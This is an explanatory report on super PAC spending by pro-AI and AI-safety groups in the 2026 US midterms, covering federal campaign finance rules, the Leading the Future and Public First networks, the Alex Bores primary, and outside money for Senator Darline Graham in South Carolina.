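# Pro-AI super PAC money in the 2026 midterms: the Republican lean and the $4.5 million spent for Senator Darline Graham

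## How outside money in US elections works, and which AI groups spend it

Groups that favor data center construction or light regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) had spent over $29 million on candidates for the US Congress by late October 2026, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, a Newsweek analysis (Rouhandeh, 2026). They spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. The most they spent on any one candidate was $4.5 million, in support of Senator Graham of South Carolina.

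Darline Graham, a Republican, took over the Senate seat of her brother, Lindsey Graham, after his death in July 2026. She was defending it in the midterms of 3 November, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's term.

The groups spent the $4.5 million on their own advertising, under rules that forbid them to give Graham anything or to plan the ads with her. Her campaign received none of it, although Rouhandeh wrote, as most political reporters would, that she "has received" the money.

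### Contributions, independent expenditures and the groups that make them

Federal law treats election money differently depending on who controls it. A contribution goes to the candidate's campaign, which can spend it on staff, travel, polling or advertising, and the law limits its size. In the 2025–2026 elections, an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits*, a guide from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes federal campaign finance reports. Ordinary political action committees (PACs), which pool donations and pass them on to candidates, could give $3,500 or $5,000 depending on their status. Primary and general elections count separately, so a donor can give twice. Free goods and services count as contributions at their normal price. To raise $4.5 million in contributions for a single election, a candidate would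 need almost 1,300 people each giving the maximum.

An independent expenditure is money that an outside person or group spends on a message urging voters to elect or defeat a named candidate, without coordinating with any candidate or party. According to the FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures*, there is no limit on the amount, and the campaign that benefits doesn't have to report it. The group pays the television station or ad agency directly, so the money never passes through the campaign. The candidate can't redirect the money, rewrite the script or take a bad ad off the air.

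Filings list money spent for a candidate (support spending) separately from money spent against one (opposition spending). If a group wanted to help Graham by attacking her opponent, it would report opposition spending under the opponent's name, and a tally of support for Graham would not include it.

Super PACs exist to spend money on elections independently of candidates. According to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, they may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies, labor unions and other PACs, but may not contribute to federal candidates, whether in cash, in kind or through jointly planned ads. Super PACs grew out of the legal change that followed the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group that wants that legal framework overturned, describes corporations and very rich donors as a major and growing source of election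 money since then in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

Super PACs must spend independently of campaigns, but the law defines coordination more narrowly than a layperson might guess. Under the FEC's *Coordinated communications*, an ad counts as coordinated only if it meets all three parts of a test. First, someone other than the campaign has to pay for it. Second, it has to be a covered kind of ad, such as one that openly urges a vote or one that names a Senate candidate in the candidate's own state within 90 days of the election. Third, the campaign and the spender must have dealt with each other in one of several listed ways. For example, the candidate asked for the ad or took a material part in choosing its audience or timing, or a shared vendor passed along the campaign's private plans. Information from public sources mostly falls outside the test, so a super PAC can generally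 use themes that a candidate posts on her website. An ad that meets all three parts becomes an in-kind contribution, which super PACs cannot lawfully make.

Outside money also moves through 501(c)(4)s, "social welfare" nonprofits named after a section of the tax code. They may do some political work and don't have to name their donors publicly, which is why people call their spending dark money. According to the Washington news outlet NOTUS, a nonprofit can pay for an "issue ad" that names a candidate and praises or attacks the candidate's record on AI. As long as the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to report the total it raised, in an annual filing to the tax authorities. A 501(c)(4) can also give to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as the donor, without naming the people or groups that funded it.

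### What the filings reveal, and when

Super PACs make two kinds of filings with the FEC. Regular reports show who gave money, what the committee spent or passed on to other committees, and how much cash remained. Expenditure notices come within a day or two of an ad and cover only the spending. The table gives the dates for the end of the 2026 campaign for committees that file quarterly.

| Filing | What it covers | Deadline | Names donors? |
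|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter report | 1 July to 30 September | 15 October | Yes |
| 48-hour notice | Independent expenditures through 14 October, once they reach $10,000 in a race | Second day after the ad appears | No |
| Pre-general report | 1 to 14 October | 22 October | Yes |
| 24-hour notice | Independent expenditures from 15 October to 1 November, once they reach $1,000 in a race | Day after the ad appears | No |
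| Post-general report | 15 October to 23 November | 3 December | Yes |
| Year-end report | 24 November to 31 December | 31 January 2027 | Yes |

The report dates come from the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* and its *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)*. A committee that spent nothing on the general election in the first two weeks of October could skip the pre-general report and cover everything from 1 October in the December report. Super PACs that file monthly instead also switch to the pre-general and post-general reports at the end of the campaign, according to the FEC's *Supplemental filing information for PACs and parties (2026)*.

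The FEC's *Independent expenditures* lists the thresholds for the notices, which apply to each race separately. A committee adds what it spent for one candidate to what it spent against that candidate's opponent, and files a notice once the total crosses the threshold. Each notice gives the amount, the date the ad went out, the firm paid, the purpose (a television ad, for example) and the candidate the ad supports or opposes. The committee also certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the spending was independent, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports*.

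The public therefore learns about late spending well before it learns who paid for it. Anyone who gave to a super PAC on 15 October could stay unnamed until 3 December, a month after the vote. For example, the nonprofit Build American AI announced the launch of Building the Future, a super PAC favoring data centers, in August 2026. Hashim and Irwin (2026) pointed out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC reported no donations through 30 September yet had spent $400,000 supporting Graham by mid-October, and concluded that it must have raised money after the quarter closed. There was a smaller gap at the end of the campaign because the 24-hour reporting period stopped on 1 November, according to the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*. An ad that first ran on the day before the election, or on election day, needed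 no notice.

The two tracks also overlap, which makes it easy to count money twice. A committee reports each expenditure in a notice and then again in its next regular report. Transfers can also be counted twice, because one committee reports giving the money away and another reports spending it. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a tally built on FEC filings, puts the spending of the main pro-AI committees at $36.0 million through 11 November and excludes a further $47.0 million in gifts to other committees. Adding the two to get $83 million would double-count any of the gifts that the recipients spent and the tally already includes. White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, a tracker of cryptocurrency and AI money, gives $444.8 million in contributions, $351.4 million in funds on hand and $131.3 million in spending, and warns against adding these figures, which cover the same money as it is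 raised, held and spent.

### Leading the Future

The largest pro-AI group is Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025 and run by Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto. It is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which put about $200 million into the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want regulations the funders oppose, and rewarding allies and potential allies in both parties.

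Leading the Future's money comes from very few people. It reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, of which $50 million came from four donors who gave $12.5 million each: Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, his wife Anna, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm and its founders gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), published after the election, gives matching totals of $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans together. Other donors gave far less. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to one affiliate, and a company of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data firm Palantir, gave $250,000 to another. The AI search company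 Perplexity also donated.

Leading the Future has claimed much larger figures, saying that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 and more than $140 million by spring 2026. Those totals include nonprofits that don't publish their donors, so outsiders can't check them. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) cites FEC filings for a total of $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. But the quarterly figures come to roughly $75 million for Leading the Future itself, and $125 million is also the network's own figure for all its affiliates at the end of 2025. The lower number is the safer one for what the public record supports.

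Public records show that Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. Hashim and Irwin write that Brockman pulled a $25 million donation after a backlash among OpenAI's staff, and that Conway, a major Democratic donor, said through an aide that he regretted giving. They work for Transformer, an AI policy newsletter whose own reporting reportedly helped stir up that backlash.

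Leading the Future doesn't buy ads for or against federal candidates itself. It passes money to two other super PACs, American Mission for Republican races and Think Big for Democratic ones. It gave each $5 million in late 2025 and another $5 million in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported a further $10 million to each in the second quarter. That brings the total to $20 million each, which matches Koltai's totals in November. These transfers favor neither party, so any Republican lean in pro-AI money had to come from how the two committees spent their equal funding, or from other groups such as Building the Future.

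The split lets the same donors send quite different messages to two groups of voters. Koltai, who studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns, found Think Big promoting Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, as a man who had fought back against MAGA, Donald Trump's political movement, without mentioning AI. American Mission's ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, also left out AI and promoted him as a "MAGA warrior".

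Leading the Future also funds two smaller groups alongside the super PACs. It gave $5 million in 2025 to Build American AI, its nonprofit advocacy arm, which can run issue ads and keep its other donors private, and $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state politics.

The donors want a single national rulebook for AI. The legal mechanism is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto called the goal a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that the group opposed state laws as such. NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Two attempts in Congress to restrict those laws failed in 2025, with opposition from both parties.

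The group's record fits neither description neatly. It supported New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, in the weakened form the governor signed, then spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had pushed for a tougher version. A group opposed to all state regulation would be very unlikely to support the act. But it is hard to see the $8 million as anything but a warning to legislators who might want more regulation.

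### The Public First network

The main opposing network, which wants stronger AI rules, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. In this network, the top organization is a nonprofit, the 501(c)(4) Public First Action, which funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and Public First PAC, which works with both.

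In June 2026 the organizers said they had raised more than $80 million, as Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported. As with Leading the Future's claims, no filing exists to check that figure against. But the super PACs must name the nonprofit when it gives to them, and by early November Koltai could trace $15.4 million from Public First Action to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC.

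Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI, is the only large donor to the nonprofit Public First Action whose name is public. It announced a gift of $20 million on 12 February (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million on 21 July (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of $40 million. Under the terms in the July announcement, Public First Action may use both gifts for public education and policy work, but not to influence the election of any candidate at the federal, state or local level.

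By the organizers' own figures, the condition on Anthropic's gifts quite possibly matters a good deal, at least on paper. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million when Public First Action reported its $80 million, so about $60 million came from other donors, more than twice what Koltai traced to the super PACs. The nonprofit could have paid for all its election work without using Anthropic's gifts. Still, a restricted gift that covers education frees unrestricted money for other uses, and the public cannot see who gave that money.

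The condition also doesn't apply to Anthropic's executives and employees, who gave much of the about $3.4 million that Public First PAC raised in the second quarter of 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million. Employees of Google and OpenAI also gave, although OpenAI's president was funding the opposing side.

In its February announcement, Anthropic said it expected Public First Action to work for public visibility into how the leading AI companies manage risks, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic also wanted a federal framework but opposed overriding state laws unless Congress put stronger safeguards in their place. Carson similarly told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. The two networks therefore both say they want national rules,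 but they disagree over whether Congress should be able to override state laws before it has written something at least as strong.

### The smaller groups

Some counts of AI money include several other organizations. One is Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI 501(c)(4) backed by David Sacks, a White House adviser. It planned to grade lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the grades to decide whom to support and oppose. As a nonprofit, it reports less than a super PAC does, and Newsweek's $29 million figure excludes spending by such groups.

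Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future, campaigns for strict AI safety rules and workers' rights. Democratic organizers founded it with money from tech workers. It is small, with nearly $400,000 in hand at the end of June. By mid-October it had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

A tally may also include Alliance for a Better Future, or the committees of Facebook's owner, Meta, which has spent its election money mainly on state politics. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that committees on both sides of the regulation debate were spending on state contests. The FEC oversees only federal elections, so a count of money for congressional candidates leaves out this state spending.

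Totals can vary widely depending on which groups are counted. Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million from AI companies and their leaders combines Anthropic's gifts with those of Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, although the two camps were spending against each other. PaidForPolitics counts only three committees on each side and leaves out Building the Future. It reports $2.3 million in pro-AI support for Darline Graham, about half of what Newsweek found.

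## August 2025 to June 2026: pro-AI money in both parties' primaries

Leading the Future claimed more than $100 million in funding at its launch in late August 2025. Vlasto and Moffatt told the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and that their network would be the "counterforce", as Fortune (2025) reported. Vlasto had already worked as the spokesman and media strategist for the crypto super PAC Fairshake.

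### The Fairshake model

Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* (2025) quotes a person familiar with how Fairshake rewarded allies and punished opponents in 2024, who told the New Yorker that "if you are anti we will tear you apart". The attacks often had nothing to do with crypto, and one ad called a candidate a liar and a bully. Fairshake spent $40.1 million on the Ohio Senate race, in which Republican Bernie Moreno beat the Democratic incumbent, Sherrod Brown (The Nation, 2026). Fairshake won almost all its races, and the next Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of ordinary money.

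Support spending helps friendly candidates get into Congress, while opposition spending is mostly meant to influence politicians who aren't in the race. If they see a colleague lose under a barrage of ads, they may decide not to sponsor the next bill. The group needs a fund large enough to make the threat believable, but it only has to carry the threat out a few times.

The model also requires allies in both parties. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a national AI law would almost certainly need support from both Republicans and Democrats, whichever party won in November.

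### Why safe seats are cheap

Each party usually picks its candidate for November in a primary. In states such as Texas and Georgia, the top two go on to a runoff if nobody wins a majority. In a safe seat, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Far fewer people vote in it than in November, and they can't choose by party because all the candidates belong to the same one. If the incumbent is retiring, most of the candidates are also little known. A few hundred thousand dollars can pay for a large part of the advertising that voters see, and the winner may keep the seat for decades.

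Chris Gober, a lawyer, ran in Texas's 10th District to succeed Michael McCaul, who was retiring. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent about $748,000 supporting Gober and accounted for nearly half of all advertising on his behalf, according to The Texas Tribune. Fairshake's Ohio budget was more than 50 times what American Mission spent on Gober.

Texas had many such openings in 2026 because of retirements and a Republican redrawing of the district lines. The network looked for similar seats elsewhere, and in April it pledged $1.5 million for candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, in three districts that Fox News described as reliably Republican. When Gober and two other Republicans won their primaries in March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) treated all three as almost certain to enter Congress.

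### Who got the support

The network's first candidate ads, which Gold (2025) reported for CNN, supported Gober in a Texas race and opposed Alex Bores, a Democrat, in a New York race. By the end of June 2026, Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates through its two arms. The table shows the main ones in the early contests.

| Candidate | Race | Support spending | Visible advantage | Primary result |
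|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Republicans** | | | | |
| Julia Letlow | Louisiana, Senate | $1.2 million | Sitting House member | Won |
| Jim Kingston | Georgia 1st | $960,000 | None obvious | Won without a runoff |
| Aaron Flint | Montana 1st | $877,000 | Trump's endorsement | Won by 30 points |
| Chris Gober | Texas 10th | $748,000 | None obvious | Won |
| Clay Fuller | Georgia 14th | $687,000 | Trump's endorsement | Won a special election |
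| Tom Sell | Texas 19th | $579,000 | Big first-round lead | Won runoff, 66% to 34% |
| Jessica Steinmann | Texas 8th | $511,000 | Trump's endorsement | Won |
| Laurie Buckhout | North Carolina 1st | $509,000 | None obvious | Won |
| **Democrats** | | | | |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Illinois 2nd | $1.4 million | Former House member | Lost |
| Melissa Bean | Illinois 8th | $1.1 million | Former House member | Won |
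| Ben McAdams | Utah 1st | $1.1 million | Former House member | Won |
| Ritchie Torres | New York 15th | $1.1 million | Incumbent | Won |

Most of the amounts come from PaidForPolitics, whose totals run to 11 November, so some of the money may have come after the primary. This matters most for Letlow, for whom American Mission had reported only $467,000 by mid-June. The exception is the amount for Flint. PaidForPolitics lists $590,000, but *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker with a running log of FEC filings, shows the figure rising from that amount to $877,000 in late May.

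Among Republicans, the network mostly backed people who had never served in Congress. Among Democrats, it chose former members trying to return and incumbents such as Torres, Joseph Morelle of New York and Jimmy Panetta of California. Not all of the Democrats it backed wanted light regulation. Yvette Clarke of New York had proposed new federal rules for AI systems used in housing, employment and credit (Shaw, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*). Her proposal is at least compatible with the single national rulebook that Leading the Future says it wants. The network may also just have wanted goodwill from an established Democrat.

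The two AI networks mostly avoided opposing each other. They nearly clashed over Jackson when Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Public First network's Democratic arm, reported spending $1 million against him, but the PAC then amended every item to zero.

### What the ads talked about

Most viewers would not have known that AI donors were paying for the ads. Wieder reported in *'I got crushed'*, for the Los Angeles Times, that an ad for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, praised her for standing up to big drug companies and fighting for local jobs. American Mission's ad for Steinmann came a little closer to mentioning AI, promising to promote "American innovation", support the police and lower the cost of living. Gober's ad mentioned investing in Texas technology to "defeat China".

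The donors had good reason to avoid AI in their ads. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Voters also didn't care very much about it. When Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance. Because the campaigns hardly raised the issue, the victories aren't evidence that voters wanted light regulation.

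### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The big exception was in Manhattan, where Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir data scientist, entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District in October 2025. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the district was so Democratic that the primary winner was very likely to replace him. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish information about their safeguards and promptly report safety incidents. New York's governor signed a weakened version in December 2025.

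Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, reported its first spending against Bores that same month and had spent $2.4 million by the end of March. In an early ad, it argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report. Other ads attacked Bores's trustworthiness by bringing up the $100,000 that a super PAC of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster, had spent supporting him in 2022. One questioned whether Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids", which presented the network to Manhattan Democrats as worried about AI safety even though it opposed Bores for pushing too hard on the issue.

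Jobs and Democracy PAC ran ads with the opposite message, describing Bores as a computer engineer who had seen the dangers of AI and written a law to deal with them. It started in February, and by 10 June it had spent just under $4 million, compared with over $6 million from Think Big. It then spent heavily in the last two weeks. PaidForPolitics puts the final totals at $15.0 million for Bores and $8.2 million against.

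Other counts differ. Sledge gives a combined total of $21.3 million for the two networks, about $2 million less. KERA News gives more than $29 million for all AI and tech groups, including $3.3 million from You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Another group supporting Bores is Dream NYC, whose two largest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety.

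Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman like Bores, won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, was a distant third.

One reading is that the attack worked, since Leading the Future's target lost. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who heads a tech industry group, said the intended lesson was that politicians who push for AI regulation without the industry's input will be attacked too.

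The other reading is that the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also pointed out that Leading the Future hadn't celebrated the result. When Axios asked for comment, Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favor a national framework.

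Neither reading explains the vote well. Lasher was the expected winner and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bores's allies outspent Think Big by almost two to one, and he still lost. A newcomer to a crowded race usually starts in single digits, so Bores might have climbed without any backlash, especially with millions of dollars in supportive advertising.

Leading the Future gained very little in policy terms. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." If the $8.2 million bought anything, it was fear among other legislators, and there is no way to count any bills they decide not to write because of it. One small piece of evidence against such fear is that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed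 to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate race that week after openly attacking AI super PAC money. But there is no sign that Fiefia faced anything like the spending against Bores.

### The party split before Darline Graham was a candidate

Leading the Future's support spending already leaned slightly Republican in the spring. The expenditures listed in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) through 10 April add up to $3.16 million for Republicans, $2.57 million for Democrats and $2.42 million against Bores, so Republicans had 55% of the support spending. By 9 July, Citation Needed's *Networks*, a page of White's tracker, showed $9.3 million for Republicans, $7.2 million for Democrats and $8 million against Democrats, which puts the Republican share of support at 56%. The Republican share would be well below half if the money against Bores counted as spending on Democrats.

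*AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, a tally from early March, shows a much stronger Republican lean, with $9.0 million for Republicans and $4.9 million for Democrats. It isn't a good guide to pro-AI money because it includes the AI-safeguards groups and Meta's spending on state races. It also lists $991,000 in spending on Gober, which is about $243,000 too high. The excess is exactly what American Mission had spent on him in December, so the tracker probably counted that money twice. By 22 June, a later version showed $16.8 million for Republicans and $21.6 million for Democrats, largely because the Public First network had spent so much on Bores. Pro-AI money alone slightly favored Republicans at that time.

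American Mission also spent $374,286 supporting Lindsey Graham, who still held the South Carolina Senate seat at the time. Citation Needed lists this separately from the group's later spending on his sister. Lindsey Graham won the June primary with 58% of the vote after his campaign spent $27 million against five challengers, according to *Out-of-state Cash Powers Graham's Primary Win*, an article in The New American that is hostile to him. American Mission's spending was equal to about 1.4% of what his campaign spent, and it may not have been for the primary. Citation Needed assigns the money to the primary and general election together, and the running log of filings through 22 June has no entry for Lindsey Graham. If the July totals include this money, it raises the Republican share by only about one percentage point.

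### How much the win rates prove

By 9 July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters and only Jackson had lost, according to CNBC. The Public First network had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

But many of these candidates were favored to win anyway. The itemized lists from Transformer and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* together name 25 candidates whom Leading the Future's two arms had supported by 22 June. At least 14 of them were clear favorites. Seven were incumbents defending their own seats, and five others, all Republicans, had Trump's endorsement. Kevin Hern, a House member running for the Senate in Oklahoma, was such a strong favorite that both AI networks spent money on him. The fourteenth, Sell, won 40% in the first round in Texas, more than double any rival's share. American Mission spent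 nothing on him in that round, then spent $579,000 on him in the opening weeks of the runoff.

Kovacevich attributes the AI groups' success to their usually supporting incumbents. This fits Think Big, since six of its nine candidates on those lists were incumbents, but only one of American Mission's 16 was. American Mission's Republicans were more often newcomers who had Trump's backing or a head start.

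Losing candidates tend to give the money more credit. Al Olszewski, who lost to Flint in Montana, said in News Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), a reprint of Wieder's article, that a grassroots candidate could not compete with $877,000 in outside ads. The ads surely didn't help him, but Flint had Trump's endorsement and won by 30 points, and the ads are unlikely to account for most of that margin.

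The money was more likely to matter in the 11 races without a clear favorite. Buckhout beat a crowded Republican field in North Carolina, and Bean beat several candidates to her left in Illinois. But nobody knows whether they would have won without the ads, and Jackson lost despite receiving more support than either of them. The most plausible case of money changing a result is on the other side, where the Public First network spent about $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. She led by only a little over 1,000 votes the morning after her primary.

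Supporting likely winners still makes sense for a group that wants influence. New members may remember who helped them, and a long list of victories makes the group's threat to everyone else more convincing. White told NPR that whichever side won would use its victories as "sort of a threat" to other candidates.

The spenders' record is weaker when measured in dollars than in seats. White's *Election results* combines AI and crypto money in the primaries for 88 seats and finds that the spenders got what they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but that only 72% of the $133.8 million went to the winning side. The other $37.6 million was spent on a few expensive defeats.

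## July and August 2026: Darline Graham's appointment and primary win

Leading the Future had almost finished its primary campaigns when a Senate contest opened in South Carolina. Lindsey Graham died of a tear in his aorta on 11 July 2026, a month after winning the Republican primary. On 13 July Governor Henry McMaster appointed Graham's sister, Darline Graham, to serve the rest of his term, which ended in January. Earlier that day Trump had written that her appointment "would be a fabulous tribute to Lindsey", according to Axios' *Lindsey Graham's sister appointed to his Senate seat* (2026).

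Graham, whom some outlets call Darline Graham Nordone, had never held elected office. She had worked in state government for 30 years and had spent the last seven running an agency for blind people that had 130 employees and a $90 million budget. She wasn't expected to seek a full term, but Trump urged her to run and endorsed her at the same time, according to States Newsroom's *Is the primary job of SC's US senator to support Trump?* (2026). She entered the race on 20 July.

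### A five-week campaign

The Republicans needed a new nominee for November, so the state held a special primary on 11 August. Candidates could file between 21 and 29 July. *PRIMARY 2026* (Earley, 2026) counted twelve who filed. States Newsroom reported that the party had certified nine, while *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP nomination to replace her late brother* (Kinnard and Collins, 2026) called it a ten-way primary. Graham made her first campaign appearance on 1 August.

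She came first without a majority, which sent her into a runoff against the runner-up, Ralph Norman. Norman was a wealthy real estate developer and a vice chair of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives in Congress. He had just lost a primary for governor. Some Republican voters told a reporter that they respected Trump's endorsement but had picked someone else, according to Michigan Public's *In South Carolina, Sen. Darline Graham advances to a GOP special primary* (2026).

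Trump held a rally for Graham in Myrtle Beach on 21 August and a telephone rally on the eve of the runoff. Semafor's *Trump tries to pull Darline Graham to victory in South Carolina* (2026) reported him saying that he had to make sure she won because he "got her into this whole thing". She beat Norman 52.3% to 47.7% in the runoff on 25 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Democrat launches first ad after Graham Nordone's runoff victory*.

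### Why the race suited outside spenders

Graham had only five weeks to raise money in contributions of $3,500 or less. She couldn't directly use the millions left in her brother's campaign account. But that account could transfer unlimited sums to the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign arm for Senate races, which paid for ads supporting her, according to OPB's *Sen Darline Graham advances to GOP Senate primary runoff* (2026).

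A super PAC with cash in the bank could start buying ads at once. *South Carolina Senate Special Primary Ad Analysis*, by the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, reports $1.8 million in ads for Graham by 10 August. Her campaign spent $494,000 of that, all but about $52,000 of it in coordination with the NRSC. Two super PACs paid for the other $1.3 million, almost three-quarters of the total.

The money also bought a larger share of the advertising than it would have in June. Candidates and groups spent a total of $4.7 million on ads for the August primary, compared with $24.6 million for the June one. An extra $1 million would have been about a sixth of all advertising in August and about a twenty-fifth in June.

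Graham had no voting record for opponents to use against her, which also left outside groups free to introduce her to voters however they liked. They mostly introduced her as Trump's choice. But the lack of a record also let Norman present her as a gamble. "You shouldn't have to guess where your next senator stands," he said in an ad quoted in Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff*.

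Groups hoping to influence federal policy also had to guess at Graham's positions, but her support for Trump made that easier. In a debate on 3 August, she said she was "100% behind" him and completely supported his agenda. His administration wanted more data centers, so a group that wanted the same could reasonably expect her to agree.

Finally, the primary winner would be the favorite for a six-year term in a state where Democrats had not won a Senate election since 1998. Axios described Graham as heavily favored over the Democratic nominee, Annie Andrews. As with the safe House seats in the spring, the primary seemed likely to decide who took office, but this winner would be one of 100 senators rather than one of 435 House members.

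Trump's endorsement made Graham a strong candidate but not a certain winner. Ten candidates he had endorsed had already lost their primaries, and polls showed a close runoff. The race was more competitive than most of the House primaries in which American Mission had backed a Trump-endorsed candidate.

### When American Mission started, and how much it spent

American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, most likely began spending for Graham in the two weeks between the primary and the runoff. AdImpact's list of her supporters through 10 August doesn't include American Mission. Citation Needed lists $1,194,965 in spending by the group for her in the runoff and general election combined, so at least some of that money was for the runoff.

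The tracker doesn't split American Mission's total by date or between the two elections, so it is unclear how much the group had spent by the runoff on 25 August. The amount could be anything up to about $1.2 million. Treating all of that as primary money would be a mistake, and treating the $4.5 million that Newsweek reported in October that way would be a bigger one.

*Follow the Money*, from the pro-Norman newsletter senateconservatives, is weak evidence that the spending started late or was small. In the week before the runoff, it listed the outside groups that it said were about to flood the state with ads against Norman, and American Mission was not among them. There was good reason to name a super PAC with Silicon Valley donors, but the list was about attacks on Norman, so it could easily have left out a group that only ran ads praising Graham.

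American Mission had already spent money on the seat. AdImpact counted $305,000 in American Mission ads for Lindsey Graham in the June primary, which was most of what the group spent on him.

### The other outside money

Several other groups spent money that helped Graham. The table combines ad-tracking estimates, federal filings and one announced budget, so some amounts are less exact than others.

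| Spender | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Security Is Strength PAC | $806,000 | Ads before the 11 August primary |
| Security Is Strength PAC | About $2.6 million | Runoff spending reported by 22 August |
| Invest in Tomorrow Coalition | About $1 million | Runoff ads against Norman |
| MAGA Inc. | $827,711 | Runoff texts and phone calls for Graham |
| Palmetto Action | $484,000 | Ads before the 11 August primary |
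| NRSC and Graham's campaign | $442,000 | Coordinated ads before the 11 August primary |
| American Mission | Up to $1,194,965 | Runoff and general election combined |

Security Is Strength and Palmetto Action had both supported Lindsey Graham, and Security Is Strength became the biggest known outside spender for his sister. Folks reported in *S.C. Succession* that it initially pledged $900,000 to her primary campaign. Security Is Strength PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 22 August, puts its running total for the runoff at about $2.6 million and lists both Graham and Norman. The newest items were $92,427 for television and $45,000 for telephone advertising, both dated 24 August, the day before the vote. The PAC had also reserved $8.4 million in airtime for the fall, first booked in late June, while Lindsey Graham was still alive.

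MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, joined at the last moment, spending $827,711. This was its largest independent expenditure of the year up to then, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump super PAC pours $828,000 into South Carolina to boost Graham Nordone* (2026), but a small sum for a group that had stockpiled about $400 million.

The NRSC's money followed different rules. A party committee can plan ads together with its candidate, so Graham had some say over those ads.

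The Invest in Tomorrow Coalition, a super PAC funded by people in the solar industry, cared more about defeating Norman, who had fought to repeal tax credits for renewable energy, than about electing Graham. The group's ads accused Norman of betraying Trump by endorsing Nikki Haley for president in 2024. *Norman looks to flip the script against solar donors* (Cama, 2026) reported that the ads didn't mention energy. Tom Matzzie, who chairs the group, said it also wanted to send a message to other members of Congress: "if they try to hurt the industry, we're going to fight back." Fairshake had used the same method for crypto, and Leading the Future had used it against Alex Bores.

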